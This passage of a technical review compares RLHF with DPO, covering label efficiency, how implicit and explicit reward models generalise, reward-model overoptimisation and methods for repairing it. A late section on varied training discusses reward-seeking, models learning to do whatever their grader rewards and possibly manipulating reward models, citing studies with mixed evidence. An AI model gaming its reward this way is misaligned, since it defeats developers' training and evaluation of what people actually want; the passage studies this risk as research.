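It isn't obvious which of the four cases describes large language models. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, which might suggest that the reward model is more likely to be misspecified. Shi and colleagues argue that when the two are the same size, the policy is more likely to be misspecified because it has to learn a score for every partial response, which is much the same reason Swamy and colleagues gave.

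Token by token, the best policy under the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{\,q(x,\,y_{\le t})/\beta}.$$

For a finished response, $q$ equals the reward. For an unfinished one, it corresponds to Swamy and colleagues' $Q$, except that it now depends on the reference policy:

$$q(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,q(x,\,y_{\le t+1})/\beta}\Big].$$

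The policy therefore has to learn how the reference model tends to continue from each point, as well as what people like. Suppose people care only about whether an explanation ends with a worked example, which earns a reward of 1. The reference policy gives an example 90% of the time after opening A and 10% of the time after opening B. A reward model can ignore the opening, but with $\beta = 1$, $q$ is $\log(0.1 + 0.9e) \approx 0.93$ for opening A and $\log(0.9 + 0.1e) \approx 0.16$ for opening B, so the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by about 2.2. DPO has to infer such adjustments from the labelled pairs, while RLHF can work them out by sampling. Shi and colleagues use this dependence on the reference policy to quantify the extra labels DPO needs.

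### How many labels each method needs

Each response in their task has two tokens. The reward for the first token is a weighted sum of $d$ features, of which only $k$ have non-zero weights, so the reward is *sparse*. They cite Yao and colleagues, who found that 4.2% to 7.5% of the features can be enough for an effective reward model. The policy's weights for the first token also have to include the expected reward from the second token, which can make nearly all $d$ weights non-zero.

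To isolate this effect, Shi and colleagues fix the second token's weights at their true values. They measure the mean squared error in the reward differences over $n$ labelled pairs. Its order is

$$\frac{k \log d}{n} \;\text{ for reward learning}, \qquad \frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO}.$$

With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 50$, the numerator is $50 \times \log 1{,}000 \approx 345$ for reward learning and 1,000 for DPO. Ignoring constants, reward learning therefore needs about a third as many labels as DPO for the same error. If $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, or about a million labels here, no method of estimating the DPO policy's weights can improve on the order $d/n$ in this task.

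The result is less useful in practice than it looks because the rate for reward learning assumes an estimator that may use only $k$ features and has to find the right ones. There are about $10^{85}$ ways of choosing 50 features from 1,000, so checking them all is impossible. A computationally efficient alternative penalises the total size of the weights, but its proved rate is only $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. At a million labels that is 0.019, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The efficient estimator may do better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't show that it beats DPO.

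The advantage is also harder to establish for the final policy than for the reward. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF's shortfall is at most of order $\sqrt{kd\log d/n}$, while DPO's can be at least of order $d^2/n$. With the same $d$ and $k$, and ignoring constants, these bounds show RLHF ahead only between about 1 million and 2.9 million labels. Ordinary reward-model training also doesn't explicitly look for sparse weights. Razin and colleagues similarly object that the construction needs non-standard reward models and an estimator tailored to one particular reward. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators are tailored to the task and that their theorems don't directly extend to three or more tokens.

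The earlier bounds of Nika and colleagues don't require sparsity. RLHF benefits under these bounds when the reward takes fewer features to describe than the policy. Nika and colleagues expect this difference to be larger in problems with a sequence of decisions than in a one-step bandit.

When the reward model is misspecified but the policy class is adequate, RLHF's bound has a constant extra term of $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of the best available reward function. The extra term in DPO's bound is the smaller of $2\varepsilon$ and a quantity proportional to $\beta$, so a developer can shrink it by lowering $\beta$ as labels accumulate. DPO therefore has the advantage here, as it does in Shi and colleagues' table, although Nika and colleagues evaluate policies by true reward alone, without the KL penalty.

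Their analysis of training speed offers another possible reason why DPO does worse in short runs. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the bound on the remaining error shrinks like $(1 - 1/n)^t$ for the reward model and $(1 - \beta/n)^t$ for DPO. With $\beta = 0.05$, DPO needs about 20 times as many steps to shrink the bound by the same factor. RLHF still has to train its policy afterwards, but the bound for that stage falls much faster, like $e^{-t}$. These are upper bounds for models with linear features, so they don't predict how long a language model takes to train.

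Shi and colleagues also varied the number of labels, training GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF both as a reward model and with DPO. The labels marked either which response was better overall or which was safer. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs. As the number of labels fell, the reward model ranked test pairs better than DPO's implicit reward for both kinds of label. This supports the idea that DPO needs more labels than reward modelling, though they used one small model and did little tuning.

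### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses

A reward model can teach a policy something on unlabelled data only if it evaluates that data more accurately than the directly trained policy would. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO compares with an explicit reward model on unfamiliar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using three models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets in two ways, with DPO and as an explicit reward model that outputs a single score. They then tested how often the explicit score and DPO's implicit reward ranked the preferred response higher, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

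The explicit models and the implicit rewards were almost equally accurate on familiar data, at 76.6% and 76.7% when averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set. On the other datasets, the explicit models averaged 66.3% and the implicit rewards 63.5%, and the explicit model was ahead in all nine combinations. Lin and colleagues report a largest drop of 7% for the implicit reward.

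They also ran separate tests for the two kinds of unfamiliar data that matter for RLHF. To test new responses to familiar prompts, they had two versions of Llama 3 answer prompts from UltraFeedback and used GPT-4 to label the answers. To test new prompts, they had models trained on Reddit summaries judge summaries of news articles. The explicit reward model did better in both tests.

A difference of about three points in accuracy can matter more once a policy trains on the scores. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds on its own responses to a different set of prompts. In these later rounds, either the explicit reward model or the DPO policy's implicit reward chose the best and worst of eight responses. The first round had raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. The later rounds raised it to 13.9% with the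 explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

Lin and colleagues' experiment closely resembles the situation Li, Xu and Yu analysed, since both reward models learned from the same labels and scored responses to prompts outside the preference data. The policy gained 3.8 points from the explicit reward model's scores and 1.0 from its own scores. The prompts and the responses were both new, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

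The gap looks larger on a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO ranks 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Four explicit reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters score between 61.9% and 70.0%. The models learned from different data, so whether the reward is implicit or explicit may explain only part of the difference.

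### The role of exact wording

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit rewards to the particular tokens in a response. Their analysis follows one training step on a pair $(y_w, y_l)$ and asks how it changes the score of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. Let $h$ be a model's hidden representation, the list of numbers it computes to encode a text, and suppose these representations stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

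$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle .$$

The score rises if the new response's representation aligns better with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's. Representations mostly encode meaning, so the new response and the preferred one don't need to share any words.

When a model is trained on one response, the change in another response's implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. A pair of identical tokens has a positive coefficient, but a pair of different tokens can have a negative one. A negative coefficient is likely when each token would have been plausible in the other's place. Training on one way of agreeing with a statement can therefore lower the reward for another.

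They prove an extreme version for pairs of one-token responses to the same prompt, where the DPO loss depends only on the output weights of the two tokens. Training never changes the weights of tokens outside the training pairs, so the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of those tokens stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can still rank them if the hidden representations separate good tokens from bad ones.

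To test this with full responses and all parameters free to change, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained four small models to prefer agreement. The explicit reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training on the original wording had reversed the ranking of the paraphrases.

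They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data. The figures are average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
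| RewardMATH | Maths problems from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did much better than the implicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They also separated responses by wider margins, which earlier work by Razin and others had found to help reinforcement learning. The gap remained when explicit models also used the representations of unfinished responses, and when implicit rewards left out the reference policy, so neither of these differences explained it.

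A policy's own answers to labelled prompts are a change of this kind because they cover familiar subjects in new words. If the token-level explanation is right, a separate reward model should help most with policy-generated responses, and its advantage is less certain for preference-free prompts from a new field. The 2024 experiments fit this pattern, although they also differed in many other ways.

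### Where implicit rewards do as well or better

Implicit rewards generalised better most clearly on maths and code, by about ten points, when models were trained on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Lin and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test. Their 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, also trained on UltraFeedback, ranked 83.0% of a benchmark's reasoning pairs correctly with an explicit reward and 71.7% with an implicit one. When they trained it on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the explicit reward scored 62.0% and the implicit one 73.6%. Neither form of reward is reliably better on a new subject.

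The two studies also got different results on familiar data. Lin and colleagues found no gap on average, whereas Razin and colleagues found one of more than ten points on UltraFeedback. They used different models, and the published averages aren't enough to tell what caused the disagreement.

Even in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the implicit reward was sometimes more accurate than the explicit one. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data ranked 75.3% of familiar pairs correctly with its implicit reward and 71.7% with an explicit one. The 2-billion-parameter model trained on Chatbot Arena was about one percentage point more accurate with its implicit reward on two of the five unfamiliar datasets.

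Implicit rewards can also generalise well to new prompts when the responses stay the same. Razin and colleagues credit Im and Li with proving this under conditions similar to those of their own theorem. Responses stay the same in the bandit experiments and in classification tasks with a fixed list of labels, but not in open-ended writing.

The token-by-token form of implicit rewards hurts them on paraphrases, but it also lets reinforcement learning use the token scores as feedback on the separate steps of a solution, as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) explains. The training data only need a label for whether each whole response was correct. An explicit model that scores steps usually needs people to label the steps, which costs much more.

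## 2022 to 2026: where the reward model fails on unlabelled data, and attempts to repair it

A reward model can rank most responses correctly and still badly degrade a policy that trains on its scores for too long. An accuracy test weights every pair equally, but training raises the probability of the highest-scoring responses, which disproportionately include ones the reward model overrates. Unlabelled data has no human judgements that would reveal these errors.

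### Why high scores collect errors

Suppose, for example, that the true quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. A response that scores 3 then has an expected quality of 1.5, because on average half of the score is error. Increasing $N$ in best-of-$N$ sampling still raises expected quality, but only by half as much as it raises the expected score.

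Now suppose that one response in a thousand has a true quality of −1, but the reward model gives it a score of 8.

| Responses sampled | Chance that the pick has the flaw | Average score of the pick | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.23 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.97 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.74 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 8.00 | −1.00 |

Quality rises and then collapses, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Ordinary labelling would probably not prevent this, because a random sample of 100 labelled pairs has about an 82% chance of containing no flawed response.

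Policy training leads to the same problem in a different way. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, so a flaw that was rare at the start can become common. The policy's responses also drift away from the ones people labelled, and the reward model's scores become unreliable. Separately, the reward model may wrongly score ordinary responses to new prompts, as in the earlier example with the true rewards reversed, and then even a short training run harms the policy.

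*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the quality lost by training on a learned reward instead of the true one depends on the reward model's mean squared error and on the inverse of the KL penalty, so the same errors reduce quality more when the penalty is weaker. The proof assumes that the errors would average out to zero over many fitted reward models, so it doesn't cover a bias that all the labellers share.

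### The first systematic measurement

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation by 2022, but plotting it accurately takes far more human judgements than most projects can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and kept a tenth of them for validation. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-$N$ or PPO without a KL penalty, and graded the results with the gold model.

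Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The average gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods, but in both, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $b$ sets how fast the errors offset that improvement.

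For best-of-$N$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a height of $a^2/4b$. Gao and colleagues show the coefficients only in graphs, so the values used here, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, are illustrative. They put the peak at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, with a gold score of 1. Best-of-$N$ has a KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which reaches 4 at about 147 responses per prompt. About 6 responses give a score of 0.75. Past the peak, the score falls back to 0.75 at about 22,000 responses and to 0 at around 24 million. Halving $b$ would double the height of the peak and move it to a KL divergence of 16.

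Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it predicted their later results for up to 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula is less natural, because its slope is infinite at the starting point, but it fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-$N$ for the same improvement, and it over-optimised more slowly. In plots of gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL distance that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

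Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. For reinforcement learning, the improvement came from a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

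The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. It made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have done, but at any given KL distance the policy was no better than one trained without the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of over-optimisation. Random error in the scores makes the true gain smaller than the apparent one, as in the invented example before the flaw, but under their assumptions it can't make quality fall. They attribute falls in quality mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, a reward model might learn from short answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

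One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 responses to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", and with 100 it picked a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. With 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model also wrongly scored above the sponge, 0.55 to 0.48. The curves measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which is itself a reward model, so they leave out its errors about people's preferences.

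The experiments also didn't vary the number of unlabelled prompts, so they are much stronger evidence about policy-generated responses than about new prompts. Overoptimization also occurs in methods like DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

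### Measurements on newer models

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of label count, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. For each proxy, they looked for the value of $N$ at which best-of-$N$ gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts.

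The peak gain grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. It still held, with a slightly looser fit, when the researchers added realistic noise that reversed a third of the labels. Because growth is this slow, each further improvement requires many more labels. Going from 30,000 labels to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 0.34, and raising it by another 0.34 would take about 3.8 million labels in total.

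A plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, explaining 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Each increase in $M$ also came from labelling more prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so the curve combines the effects of more labels and more varied ones.

The same researchers prove an upper bound on the gain in a simplified model, where $K$ is the KL divergence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true reward, and $p$ the fraction of all responses that would be suitable for a given prompt:

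$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

If $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is 4.1 with 3,000 comparisons and 8.7 with 300,000. In this model, collecting a hundred times as many labels roughly doubles the KL distance worth using and raises the limit on the gain from 2.9 to 4.2 standard deviations.

But the model leaves out most of what makes unlabelled data useful. It gives every response an independent reward, so a comparison provides no information about any response outside the pair. The proxies in the experiments did generalise, since they scored new responses to new prompts. Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-$N$ and a reweighting of stored responses that approximates the best KL-penalised policy, without training any policies.

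### Reweighting the labels that exist

If people will label nothing more, a developer can still change how much each existing label counts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model during training and give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a labelled pair is

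$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting policy, which wrote both responses.

Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 150 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can represent only "longer is better" or "longer is worse". Nine in ten labelled pairs compare summaries of under 150 words, so the reward model learns "longer is better", and the policy's summaries grow past 150 words. The policy may now be five times as likely as the starting policy to write each summary in the long pairs, and a fifth as likely to write each one in the short pairs. Multiplying the two ratios in each pair gives the long pairs a weight of 25 and the short pairs a weight of 0.04. Refitted with these weights, the reward model learns "longer is worse", which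 is right for the summaries the policy now writes.

The procedure depends on the reward model being misspecified. A model that could represent both the rise and the fall would learn them from enough ordinary labels without weights. In the example, weighting also makes the result depend on a tenth of the labels, so any mistakes in them matter far more. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound for the refitted reward model that is proportional to the largest possible weight.

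They trained policies in rounds, refitting the reward model before each new round and measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model both to supply the labels and to evaluate the results. On Reddit summaries, three rounds raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. The win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. Both models gained only about three points on chatbot instructions.

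The weights themselves may explain little of this improvement. In a separate set of single runs with the Pythia model, the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the optimiser and value network | 60.0% |
| PPO, measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
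| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point for the KL penalty gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points with no change to the reward model. Refitting the reward model accounts for one to four points, and repeated runs of the full method differed by about two or three. To keep the weights stable, the researchers also raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a billion into a weight of 1.02, so almost every pair counts about as much as before.

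Reweighting fails when no labelled pair resembles what the policy now writes, because there are no relevant pairs to weight more heavily. It also requires the probability of each labelled response under the policy that wrote it, which developers often can't obtain for a public dataset with responses from many models.

### Training the reward model on unlabelled text

Unlabelled data can also be used to train the reward model itself. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a generative reward model that reads a prompt and two responses and writes "A" or "B" for the better one. The model first learns to write pairs of responses to prompts, which needs no labels, and then learns to predict people's choices.

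The second stage includes label smoothing, which treats each label as only 90% certain. For a pair with logits $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ for the two answers, where A is the preferred response, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma(Z_a - Z_b) + 0.1\,(Z_a - Z_b).$$

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the logits grows, whereas this loss is smallest when the gap is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. This discourages the extreme scores that contribute to over-optimisation, at least on the labelled pairs.

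On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two stored responses, an 8-billion-parameter GRAM scored 11.0 points higher than an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data. It scored 5.1 points higher than a generative reward model trained without the unlabelled stage or label smoothing. The second gap is closer to what the unlabelled stage adds, though it includes the effect of label smoothing. Wang and colleagues simulated the unlabelled data by hiding the labels on 400,000 labelled pairs. The experiment therefore shows that practice at writing responses helps, but it doesn't test how the model does after training on text from a field where it has no labels.

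Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R2*, have the reward model label its own training data. They first train a separate model to write reasons for a preferred choice, using about 40,500 examples that include such reasons. That model adds reasons to a million labelled pairs, from which the reward model learns to explain its choices. The reward model then goes through three rounds of self-training, each with 500,000 new unlabelled pairs. In each round, it chooses the better response in each pair, the separate model writes reasons for the choice, and the reward model trains on the result.

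On RM-Bench, another ranking test, the finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 10.1 points higher than an ordinary reward model and 6.9 points higher than a plain generative one. Part of that gain comes from learning to reason before answering.

Self-training fails when the reward model's labels are wrong, because each round trains on the previous round's mistakes. The researchers take a majority vote over several predictions, discard labels with low confidence, and remove badly formed reasons. These filters catch unstable or uncertain errors, but a confident and consistent error passes all of them. The justifying model then receives the wrong label as part of its input and writes an argument for it. These errors are also the most dangerous in policy training, because they reliably earn high scores.

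Both gains are for ranking stored responses, which was a poor guide to policy training in Amazon's experience with HelpSteer3.

### Collecting a few new labels

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) collects new labels on the policy's current responses during training, to get the most benefit from a small number of labels. The policy trains with online DPO on pairs that the reward model labels. At intervals, the researchers collect true labels for a few of the pairs, usually those where the reward model's two scores are closest. Both models train on these true labels, and the updated reward model then labels more large batches. The reward model never trains on its own labels, which avoids the feedback loop in self-training.

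On four artificial tasks with known rewards, such as fitting as many words as possible from a list into a short text, the method used 1,600 labels at the start and 1,000 to 4,000 during training. The reward model labelled another 16,000 to 64,000 pairs. On two of the tasks, the policy reached a higher true reward than one trained with the same number of true labels but no reward-model labels. On a third, it reached the maximum sooner.

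In a preliminary experiment, Singhal and colleagues collected 50,000 labels on the starting policy's responses and never updated the reward model. Training the policy on its own responses beat plain DPO on all four tasks, in line with the other 2024 results. But these policies earned lower rewards than those trained with far fewer labels collected during training, because labels were more useful when they covered the policy's current responses.

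Gao and colleagues use a simple calculation to estimate how the benefit grows with the number of rounds. Suppose a developer splits a run of length $d$ into $k$ equal parts and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final score increases by $b\,d\log k$. Going from one round to four then helps as much as going from four to sixteen. The term with $a$ doesn't change, so fresh labels don't reduce the ordinary random error in the scores.

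Updating a reward model can repair it only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert model provided the feedback and a proxy reward model learned to predict its numerical scores. After each update the proxy agreed with the expert again, but the policy over-optimised it within 200 training steps, so a developer would have had to collect new feedback about that often. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was much more robust, perhaps because a comment carries more information than a number.

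### Varied training and reward-seeking

Adding more kinds of prompts could help protect the reward model, since a trick that fools it on one kind of task may not work on another. But recent theory suggests that it could also encourage reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whatever the task was meant to achieve. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

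A rough count shows why this could happen. If 10,000 training episodes are spread evenly over 10 environments, a habit that earns reward in only one of them has 1,000 chances to be rewarded. With 1,000 environments, it has 10. A strategy that earns reward in every environment has 10,000 chances in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a toy model, where enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it is very rare at the start.

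This is a prediction about training environments, not a test of adding preference-free prompts to RLHF. It is unclear whether new prompts scored by the same reward model count as new environments in the relevant sense. The evidence on reward-seeking itself is also mixed. Apollo and OpenAI found signs that it increased during the training of an OpenAI model, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both studies concerned training with checkable rewards.

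If reward-seeking did emerge in RLHF, the measured curves might no longer apply. Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and they expected their formulas to fail for models that were.

### Checks during training

The most direct check is to repeat the human comparisons suggested earlier for new prompts at several points during training, without training on the resulting labels. With 400 comparisons at each of two checkpoints, a drop in agreement with the reward model from 75% to 65% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The comparisons should include many high-scoring responses, where ByteDance's researchers found the worst errors.

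Agreement can also help a developer choose a reward model before policy training starts. In the 2026 experiments with an expert model, proxies whose scores agreed more closely with the expert's generally withstood more optimisation.

Comparing several reward models is cheaper because it needs no new labels. Models trained on different samples of the data, or from different starting networks, tend to disagree about responses unlike any that were labelled. A developer can send those responses to labellers, or train the policy on the lowest of the models' scores. Ackermann and colleagues cite several groups that improved policies by training on such ensembles. One of them, Eisenstein and colleagues, concluded that ensembles reduce reward model exploitation but don't eliminate it. Agreement among the models is weak evidence of accuracy when they all learned from the same people, because if those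 labellers favoured copied sentences, every model will too.

The third check is to plot true quality against KL distance, with quality rated by people or a judge that had no part in training the reward model. The plot shows when to stop, and for best-of-$N$ it can give some advance warning. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the gain divided by $d$ is a straight line in $d$, so two early measurements are enough to estimate the peak. In the illustration above, the measured gains would be 0.75 at $d = 1$ and about 0.94 at $d = 1.5$. Dividing by $d$ gives 0.75 and 0.625, and the line through these points puts the peak at $d = 2$. Real measurements are noisy, however. If the second gain came out at 1.0 instead of 0.94, the estimated peak would move to $d = 2.75$, where the true score has already fallen from its peak of 1.0 to 0.86.
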